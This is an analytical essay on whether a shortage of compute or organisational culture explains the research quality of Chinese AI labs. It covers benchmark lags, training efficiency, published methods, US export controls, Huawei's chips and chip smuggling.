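# Compute and organisational culture as explanations of research quality in Chinese AI labs

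## The two explanations and the labs they are about

Chinese AI laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, that perform close to the best American ones. They use much less compute, meaning the processing capacity a lab can use, whether it owns the chips or rents them. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that in October 2026 Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks. Moonshot has far fewer chips than OpenAI. How do such labs get so close, and why are they so rarely the first to reach a new level of performance when they have so many able researchers?

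One explanation is that Chinese labs have less compute. Nobody can work out on paper whether a new training method will help a large model, so researchers have to train one and see. A lab with a tenth of the chips tests fewer ideas, tests them on smaller models and gets its results later. It is sensible for such a lab to use its chips on methods that another lab has already shown to work. If this explanation is right, outsiders are mistaking a shortage of chips for timidity, and the same researchers would do OpenAI's kind of research if they had OpenAI's chips.

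The other explanation is organisational culture, meaning how a lab hires, divides authority, allocates compute, rewards people and chooses problems. A lab can use its chips badly. Managers who promote people for leaderboard scores will get higher scores, while those who let a young researcher test a hunch on a few hundred chips will occasionally get a new architecture. On this view, more chips would let a cautious lab build larger versions of what it already makes, while an adventurous lab would do original work even with modest compute.

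The two explanations are compatible. A shortage of chips can create habits that outlast it, and managers decide whether the shortage falls on researchers or customers. The importance of each explanation may also depend on the result in question. Compute could largely determine how capable a lab's best model is while having much less effect on whether the ideas in it are the lab's own. A rival explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* treats distillation as probably a partial factor, since Chinese labs also publish technical reports with real innovations.

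People who run these labs debated the same question in public on 10 January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and the start-up Zhipu. Founders and research leaders from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent spoke, but DeepSeek did not take part. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* gives an abridged translation. Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Qwen, put the chance that a Chinese company would lead the field within three to five years at 20 per cent, and thought even that was optimistic. Lin estimated that American labs might have ten to a hundred times as much compute as Chinese labs. Lin also said that American labs could put much of theirs into the next generation of research, while work for customers took up most of Qwen's chips.

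Lin then asked whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor. In Lin's account, the rich can waste chips on models that turn out to be useless, while the poor have to design their algorithms and computing infrastructure to fit each other, which people who can buy more hardware have little incentive to do. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, a second translation, uses the terms "rich-people innovation" and "poor-people innovation". Lin's question complicates both explanations. If scarcity makes researchers more inventive, less compute need not mean worse research, but culture alone can't explain the inventiveness because it comes partly from scarcity.

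Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, agreed that chipmaking equipment was a bottleneck but gave more weight to what he called subjective factors. He said Chinese teams are very good at fast following. Once somebody has proved an approach, they reproduce it within months and often improve on it. But he said too few people will bet on a new paradigm, an approach that nobody has yet shown to be feasible. The speakers made these remarks on stage, and each was generalising from the places he knew. Lin's team sits inside a cloud business with a great many customers, so a lab with fewer customers may divide its chips differently.

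### What a lab does with its chips

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and running it mostly means multiplying them by other numbers and adding the results. AI chips, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia, perform huge numbers of these multiplications at once. They need fast memory close by, because their arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives, and fast links to other chips, because a large model does not fit on one chip.

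Labs build a model in stages. The longest is usually pretraining. The model receives text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and predicts the next one; after each batch of predictions an algorithm nudges the parameters so that the correct tokens become a little more likely. A standard approximation for the number of arithmetic operations this takes is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters at work on each token and D the number of tokens. Suppose N is 20 billion and D is 30 trillion. Then C comes to 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about six weeks.

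N includes only active parameters, so labs short of compute have a strong reason to use mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through a small part of the model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for each input token and 16 billion for each output token (DeepSeek, 2026).

Post-training turns this predictor of text into a useful assistant. In one part of it, the model is trained further to imitate examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can check whether code runs. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, told the summit that users had asked the company's GLM-4.5 for a playable version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* and got one full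 of bugs. Zhipu then collected many programming environments in which the model could practise and software could check the outcome. Generating all those attempts also takes compute.

Once a lab releases a model, it has to serve it, which means running it to answer users. Each token takes little computation, roughly 2 × N operations, but users request a great many, and coding agents add more by repeatedly rereading long files and calling tools. The chips must also store intermediate results for all the text in a session, in what is called the KV cache. According to DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory and an eighth as much disk storage for this cache as its predecessor did. Such savings let a lab serve more people on the chips it has.

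The rest of the compute goes to experiments. Researchers do many runs before the final one, mostly small and often unsuccessful, to find out what should go into it. Lin described how this worked at Qwen in 2023. The team lacked the resources to try everything on a model with 7 billion parameters, so it used an internal model with 1.8 billion, which by the formula above takes about a quarter of the compute to train on the same text. (A junior colleague then proposed releasing the small model publicly so that students without chips could run their experiments and graduate on time.) However, a method that works at 1.8 billion parameters may fail at a hundred times the size.

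Labs use the same stock of compute to train models, serve customers and run experiments. Experiments are easier to cut than serving, because paying customers notice at once when a service slows down, while hardly anyone outside the lab notices when an experiment is skipped. Lin's remark about customers therefore matters more for research than the raw ratio of Chinese to American chips.

### The labs

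Seven labs matter most here. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are independent companies funded by investors and sales. The Qwen team, ByteDance Seed and Tencent's model group belong to large internet companies and can draw on the parent's revenue, though the parent also has other uses for its chips.

DeepSeek grew out of a Chinese hedge fund and for years took no outside money. Its first outside round, in June 2026, raised more than $7 billion, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share of the round, according to Dina (2026), in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that a round of nearly $16 billion followed in October, with some powerful state-backed institutions among the investors. The company releases open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and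 sells access to them over the internet. 宋 (2026), in *DeepSeek 完成史上最大规模融资*, puts its annualised revenue at about $1 billion. Its latest model is the October update of V4.1-Flash, and a larger V4.1-Pro is still to come.

Moonshot AI is a venture-funded start-up founded by Yang Zhilin. It sells subscriptions to its Kimi assistant and coding tools, along with access to the models behind them. In early November, it put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters, online (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026).

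Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in 2019. It has built much of its business on state customers and now also sells a coding subscription. It opened its newest model, GLM-5.4, to outside developers on 2 December 2026, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026). 吕 (2026) reports in *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* that Zhipu's managers expect to release GLM-5.5 the same month, with around 3 trillion parameters, about four times as many as the current base model.

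MiniMax makes language models and video generators, and charges for both by use. It and Zhipu both went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Together they raised over $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. MiniMax says its October language model, M3.1 Flash, runs nearly three times as fast as before and costs 70 per cent less to use.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, funds the Qwen team and sells its models largely through Alibaba Cloud. Qwen4-Max, released in November 2026, has 2.4 trillion parameters. Alibaba has kept its weights closed, a break with earlier Qwen flagships (Stan, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, 2026). Alibaba also designs chips, and it is training the next Qwen on them, according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026).

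ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, funds its Seed research division itself. The company offers AI to consumers through the Doubao chatbot and to businesses through its cloud platform, Volcano Engine. *Chinese firms including DeepSeek, MiniMax unveil new AI achievements* (Liu, 2026) describes one of its 2026 releases, the video model Seedance 2.5.

Tencent owns the messaging service WeChat, and most of the products it can put its models into are for consumers. In January, Yao planned to make the models useful to Tencent's own staff first and to learn from their daily work, a kind of data that start-ups have to buy. Tencent's latest model, Hunyuan 4, came out in early November 2026, and *Alibaba представляє нову флагманську модель штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) lists it among recent Chinese launches. Tencent is also one of DeepSeek's largest outside backers.

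### Why the answer matters

The United States restricts the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China and, since November 2026, the remote use of such chips by Chinese companies. The effect of these export controls depends on how research works inside the labs. If compute determines the quality of research, withholding chips slows it fairly directly, and research would speed up again if the rules were relaxed or Chinese chipmakers succeeded. If organisation matters more, the controls still limit how large a model a lab can train and how many users it can serve, but they hardly affect its supply of ideas, and many more chips would not by themselves produce a new paradigm. If the labs Lin calls poor are better innovators in some respects, the controls may also be encouraging them to become more efficient, which makes the controls less effective.

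American rules are only part of the reason compute is scarce. Brookings also cites the smaller budgets of Chinese firms and Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chip, which were meant to protect China's own chip industry after Washington had relaxed its controls on the chip. Money has become less of an obstacle for DeepSeek, at least. DeepSeek is the obvious example for the culture explanation, since Yao had praised it at the summit for caring less about benchmark scores than about what is worth doing. Yet computing power is the central priority of its October funding round, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026), and the company is reportedly building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. Liang evidently does not think that a good research culture makes up for a lack of chips.

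## How good the research of Chinese labs is

People who praise a lab's research may mean that its models are capable, that it uses its chips efficiently, that its ideas are original, or that its models are useful outside benchmarks. How well Chinese labs do varies widely across these four measures.

### Capability

To say how many months a Chinese model lags behind the frontier, meaning the most capable models in the world at the time, evaluators first need a single scale of ability. Average scores will not do, because old benchmarks become too easy and few models have taken all the same tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) adapts a method from the scoring of school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is

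p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A computer then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the record of right and wrong answers. CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The American frontier reached about DeepSeek's level in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, so the lag is about eight months.

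Here are some of the scores behind that estimate:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software, public tasks | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewriting software, private tasks | 78% | 60% | 44% |
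| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract puzzles, mostly private | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% |

The size of the lag depends on how much weight each field gets. CAISI weights five fields equally, so its one hacking benchmark counts as much as its three mathematics benchmarks together. In mathematics and science, DeepSeek's model was roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was only two months old, so giving mathematics more weight would shorten the lag. However, CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly.

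Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its data up to December 2025 show that American labs had built every frontier model since 2023. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) covers January to May 2026 and compares open-weight models with closed ones. This is nearly the same as comparing Chinese models with American ones, since Chinese labs make the best open-weight models.

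Edwards and Emberson's figure of four months is closer to CAISI's eight than it looks, because they also found an average gap of 8 index points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in late 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

The lag between Chinese and American models is hard to measure partly because labs release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American score exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer scaling01, describes three ways to handle this: counting from the nearest frontier model below the Chinese one, counting from the nearest above, or fitting a smooth line through all the frontier models. For example, a Qwen reasoning model that Alibaba released on 25 July 2025 scores 145.3 on Epoch's index. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached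 144.0 in late March, and OpenAI's o3 had reached 146.8 in mid-April. The lag is four months counting from Gemini and a little over three counting from o3. The uncertainty in the Qwen model's score matters more than this difference, because Epoch's interval runs from 141.9 to 148.4, which is more than five months of frontier progress.

All these estimates are consistent with a lag of four to eight months in the first half of 2026. In July, many observers thought the lag had nearly gone. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in the text ranking of Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. But Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the gap had shrunk only to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. ChinaTechNews'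 *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May. By October the figure in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) was about 3 per cent.

Gaps in benchmark scores are a poor guide to how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. The gap shrinks whenever a benchmark has too few hard questions to separate the models, even if the weaker model has not caught up. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 percentage points in competition mathematics and by 34 in rewriting software.

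Commentary had become more pessimistic by late November. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) forecast that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and an American crackdown on distillation. That is only a month more than the gap CAISI had measured in April, and well within the range Epoch has recorded since 2023.

Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A lab's current model falls further behind the frontier while the lab prepares the next one. If the interval doubles to twelve months and each new model is as close to the frontier on release as the last one was, the average lag grows by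 three months. Zhipu has already delayed GLM-5.5, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026).

### Efficiency

Epoch lists estimates of training compute next to its capability scores. DeepSeek trained its May 2025 version of R1, a reasoning model, with about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations, and it scored 141.8. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, scored 141.6 and took about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations, eight times as many. xAI's Grok 3 took almost a hundred times the compute of DeepSeek-V3.1 for the same score, but that gap mostly reflects xAI's inefficient use of compute, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet also beat Grok 3 with a tenth of its compute.

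American labs also build small models, which allow a fairer comparison. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, on 5 August 2025, eleven days after the Qwen model described above. The two models took almost the same compute, 4.9 × 10²⁴ and 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's scored 139.6 and Alibaba's 145.3, a gap equal to about five months of frontier progress, although the uncertainty intervals overlap. OpenAI may not have put its full effort into a model it was giving away. The compute estimates also leave out the compute used for experiments and, if a lab trained its model on a stronger model's answers, the compute used to build the stronger model.

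For customers, greater efficiency can mean lower prices. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, found that Chinese models cost up to 17 times less than comparable American ones on platforms such as OpenRouter, according to a translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). These are prices per token, however, and a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs more tokens to finish a job.

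CAISI compared the cost of completing whole tasks with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, using tasks that both solved. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. DeepSeek had improved a good deal since September 2025, when CAISI found that its models did worse than American ones on cost.

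At least some of the labs have since lost this advantage. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) cites Artificial Analysis figures from early December, when Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01. OpenAI's model also scored higher, 57 against 42. Prices include profit margins and the cost of chips, so a lab with worse hardware may have to charge more for equally good engineering. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance is a better measure of research quality, and on that measure the evidence favours the Chinese labs, though most of it dates from 2025.

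### Originality

Originality is hard to score, but one can check whether referees accepted an idea, whether a conference gave it a prize and whether other labs use it. DeepSeek's R1 is the best-documented case. OpenAI had shown with o1-preview in September 2024 that a model can get much better at mathematics and programming by reasoning at length before it answers, but OpenAI did not publish its training method. DeepSeek released R1 four months later with a paper that explained how to build such a model, and *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version in September 2025. Although DeepSeek was pursuing a capability that OpenAI had already demonstrated, its main scientific result was new. It found that reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers, can produce long reasoning even when the model has no human-written reasoning to imitate.

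Other labs have taken up DeepSeek's methods. The algorithm behind R1, group relative policy optimisation, has a model answer the same question many times and rewards each answer according to how far it beats the group's average. The lab therefore doesn't have to train a second large model to estimate how well the first should be doing. DeepSeek published the algorithm in 2024, and the French company Mistral used a version of it for its Magistral reasoning models in 2025. Moonshot built Kimi K2 with DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts.

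Chinese labs also won major prizes in 2025. A paper by DeepSeek and its university partners won a best paper award at ACL, the main conference on language processing. It was about sparse attention, in which a model attends only to selected parts of a long text. The Qwen team won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a study of gates that filter the output of a model's attention layers. Both papers improve the transformer, the architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all language models still use.

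Moonshot adapted an optimiser called Muon, which the American researcher Keller Jordan and collaborators had devised in 2024, to work on a model with a trillion parameters. An optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and training had become unstable at that scale. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, told the January summit that Muon had doubled the company's token efficiency, so that a model learns as much from half the text, ChinaTalk reports. He also said that the company's Kimi Linear architecture beats ordinary attention on long tasks and runs six to ten times as fast. If other labs reproduce that result, it would be a larger contribution than its work on Muon.

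All these measures favour labs that publish. OpenAI can't win a prize for a method it keeps secret, and outsiders can't see which Chinese ideas American labs have adopted without saying so. National counts of papers are even less useful. Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that China produced 41 per cent of top AI publications, but that figure covers universities as well as companies. The record does show that several Chinese labs, above all DeepSeek, produce methods that specialists elsewhere think worth using. It contains no new paradigm on the scale of reasoning models, which came from OpenAI.

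### Usefulness beyond benchmarks

In DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both roughly two months old. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind the frontier. The results differ because DeepSeek and CAISI chose different benchmarks. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 percentage points on public software tasks and by 34 on private ones.

Some Chinese labs may train for the public tests, but these figures are weak evidence of it. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 73 per cent on the public tasks and 41 per cent on the private ones, almost the same as DeepSeek's 74 and 44. A simpler explanation is that the public benchmark has become too easy to separate a good model from a very good one.

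Two hacking tests give a closer look at long practical tasks. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), ran them on Kimi K3 in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the model's release, describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In the second test, on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, the best American models gained full control of the target about 20 times on average, while Kimi K3 never did. Both tests cover one narrow skill, and the institutes did not estimate a lag in months.

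Progress since then has been quick. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which Zhipu's GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Epoch's researchers could not get it to do the same with Chrome.

Chinese models do worse on broader work. By 8 December, none was among the top ten on Artificial Analysis's main index, according to Huxiu. MiniMax-M4 came twelfth with 47 points, 18 behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January, the best Chinese model was only 4 points behind the leader. Part of the change comes from the test, which now gives 60 per cent of the weight to unpublished questions and 55 per cent to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Chinese models are weaker at both. But the gap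 also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which is not sympathetic to Chinese labs, found that open-weight Chinese models are widely used across the American economy. It attributed this to their low cost, the freedom to customise them and their close-to-frontier performance. Customers evidently do not need the best model for many jobs.

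### Whether the gap is widening

Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said at the January summit that the gap between Chinese and American labs "might still be widening", because most American models are closed. Chinese labs had just released a run of strong open-weight models, and some people thought they had overtaken the Americans. Tang warned that this success among open models was making Chinese labs overconfident.

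CAISI and Epoch do score closed models once a lab has released them, and at first their data went against Tang. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch's index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, among the strongest Chinese models, scored 145.3, a gap of 8.7 points. The average gap between open and closed models from January to May 2026 was about the same, at 8 points. Bloomberg Intelligence's percentage gap, a rougher measure, narrowed from May to June. Until the summer, the gap was steady or narrowing.

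The frontier sped up in the autumn. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on Epoch's index in November, 5 points above the previous record, a gain that would have taken about four months at the earlier pace. Over the year since Gemini 3 Pro, the frontier had risen by 20 points, compared with the 14 expected from the trend. Together with the Artificial Analysis scores, this suggests that Tang's warning, premature in January, is now correct for released models. However, a month of fast American releases is a short period to judge by, and a strong GLM-5.5 or DeepSeek V4.1-Pro could reverse some of the change.

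Nobody outside the labs can test whether what Tang said holds for unreleased models. Published estimates of the lag compare release dates, so if American labs hold back finished models for longer than Chinese labs do, the true lag is longer than any of the estimates.

Chinese labs do best on measures that account for their resources, such as performance per unit of training compute or price per token, and on their record of published and adopted methods. They do worse on private tests and long practical tasks, and none has been the first to reach a new level on Epoch's index. On cost per finished task, DeepSeek came out ahead in April, and OpenAI did better than Zhipu in December.

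## Export controls and the compute Chinese labs still have

Judging how well a lab uses its chips requires knowing how many it has, and outsiders know that much less precisely than they know its benchmark scores. Chinese labs do not publish inventories. Some of the chips they use are in Malaysia, others reached China through smugglers, and the American rules on what Chinese companies may buy have changed almost every year since 2022.

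### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, issues the export controls. It mostly sets technical thresholds instead of banning products by name, and a company that wants to sell China a chip above the threshold needs a licence. The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each value

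Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, so multiplying that rate by the numbers' length in bits makes speeds in different formats roughly comparable. Nvidia's H100, for example, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The controls of October 2022 applied to chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 and H100 met both conditions. Nvidia then made versions for China, the A800 and H800, that calculated just as fast but had slower links. Slow links hold back a large training run, but engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on 2,048 H800s in about 2.8 million chip-hours. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.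 Each chip therefore sustained about a third of its peak speed, which is normal for a large run. While the H800 was on sale, the 2022 chip rules did little to reduce the computing power available to Chinese labs. The same package also restricted tools for making advanced chips, and those restrictions have probably mattered more.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about link speed, which ended sales of the A800 and H800. It also restricted most data-centre chips with a TPP of 2,400 or more, and some weaker ones with high performance for their silicon area, so that buyers could not get round the limit by combining many small chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368. The rule limited arithmetic but not memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 faster memory than the H100's. This made the H20 good for serving users, though poor for pretraining. BIS also began to require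 a licence for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, so a Chinese firm could no longer buy them through a subsidiary in Singapore, though it could still rent them there.

BIS aimed its December 2024 rules at China's own chipmakers. It restricted the sale of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China, tightened the controls on chipmaking tools and added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers. AI processors need HBM, which consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Labs that ran Nvidia chips noticed no immediate change.

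In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 would need an export licence too. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. The government reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to grant licences in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were questioning the chip's security and discouraging companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales were only about $50 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025, so the reversal restored hardly any supply.

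In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an H100 with larger and faster memory, to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25 per cent. BIS wrote the decision into its rules in January 2026. It would consider licences case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second. It also capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers. The H200 has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20.

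The decision on H200 exports was potentially the largest change in supply since 2023. Khan, Burga and colleagues analysed these exports just before the decision became public, in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They estimated that Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H100 and H200, is roughly equal to its successor, Blackwell, for many kinds of serving, but that Blackwell has a 1.5-fold advantage in training clusters. On that estimate, a Chinese lab with free access to Hopper chips could build a training cluster as capable as an American one for about 50 per cent more money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reached a similar judgement about the short term, but found no sign that H200 sales were weakening China's drive to replace American chips.

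That drive is also why Beijing limited imports of the H200. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want the whole chain, from chips to applications (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). An engineer with plenty of H200s has little reason to struggle with a Huawei chip. A reader's comment on an Asia Society page said the ten approved Chinese companies had received none because Beijing had told buyers to hold off, though a comment is weak evidence for the exact number.

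This table shows how the strongest chip that could legally be sold changed. The last two columns compare it with Nvidia's leading Blackwell chip, the B300, in 16-bit arithmetic and memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can read its memory).

| Period | Strongest Nvidia data-centre chip open to Chinese buyers | Arithmetic, share of a B300 | Memory bandwidth, share of a B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | A100 | 12% | 25% |
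| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | 40% | 42% |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 6% | 50% |
| April to July 2025 | None in practice | – | – |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | 6% | 50% |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | 40% | 60% |

The controls hurt training most from late 2023. A lab that bought H800s in 2023 was still using them years later, so the effect grew slowly as American labs replaced their chips and Chinese labs couldn't.

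### Chips made in China

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. It has trouble producing enough of them for two reasons related to the export controls.

One constraint on Chinese chipmaking is lithography, the step in which a machine prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell them to China. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, uses older machines whose light has a longer wavelength, and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines. Each extra exposure takes time and has to line up with the last one, so SMIC produces fewer working chips from the same amount of equipment.

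For a while Huawei also had processors from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. In 2024 TSMC discovered that chips it had made for another customer had ended up in Huawei's products, and stopped the shipments. BIS then made foundries presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise. Its November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to overcome that presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

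The other difficulty is memory, because Huawei can't finish an AI chip without HBM. If HBM runs short, more processors from SMIC do not help. Huawei stockpiled foreign HBM before the December 2024 rules, and the Chinese company CXMT is learning to make it.

Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, released in 2026, is still weaker than Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The gap in total output is larger. Feith cites an Institute for Progress estimate that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have the combined processing capacity of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s, against 6.89 million for the United States. That is about 1 to 2 per cent of American output, and AI labs have to share it with Huawei's other customers.

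Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon and Alibaba, also design AI chips, but they face the same shortages of advanced manufacturing and memory. The labs have so far used Chinese chips more for serving than for training. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that Huawei and Cambricon chips had begun to serve strong open-weight models, and that some labs had started training on domestic hardware. Serving is an easier place to start because a failed chip only makes a few users wait while another takes over, whereas a failure in a large training run can hold up thousands of chips. Nvidia's software is also more mature, and a team that switches away from it has to rewrite and test much of its own code.

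Alibaba's work on the next Qwen shows that training without Nvidia is possible, but it is not yet the norm. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Blablová and Rahman for Epoch AI, lists Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek among the developers that still rely primarily on Nvidia. It also found that Chinese hardware had been closing the gap on a range of measures. The gap in the quality of individual chips may therefore shrink some years before the gap in quantity does.

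### Smuggled chips

Smuggling changes the total compute in China. In *No Red Flags*, a study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity had ended up there.

Part of Nanos and colleagues' evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much in servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Much of this gap arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that not all the servers are restricted, but those coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers and about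 as much as AI servers. They value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, $11 billion buys about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. A modern Nvidia chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so these would need about 0.44 gigawatts. The chips in the public trade figures for 2026 therefore account for less than a third of the 1.5 gigawatts. The rest must come from other years or other routes, for which the firm relies on private sources. It believes re-exports from the United States are the largest route.

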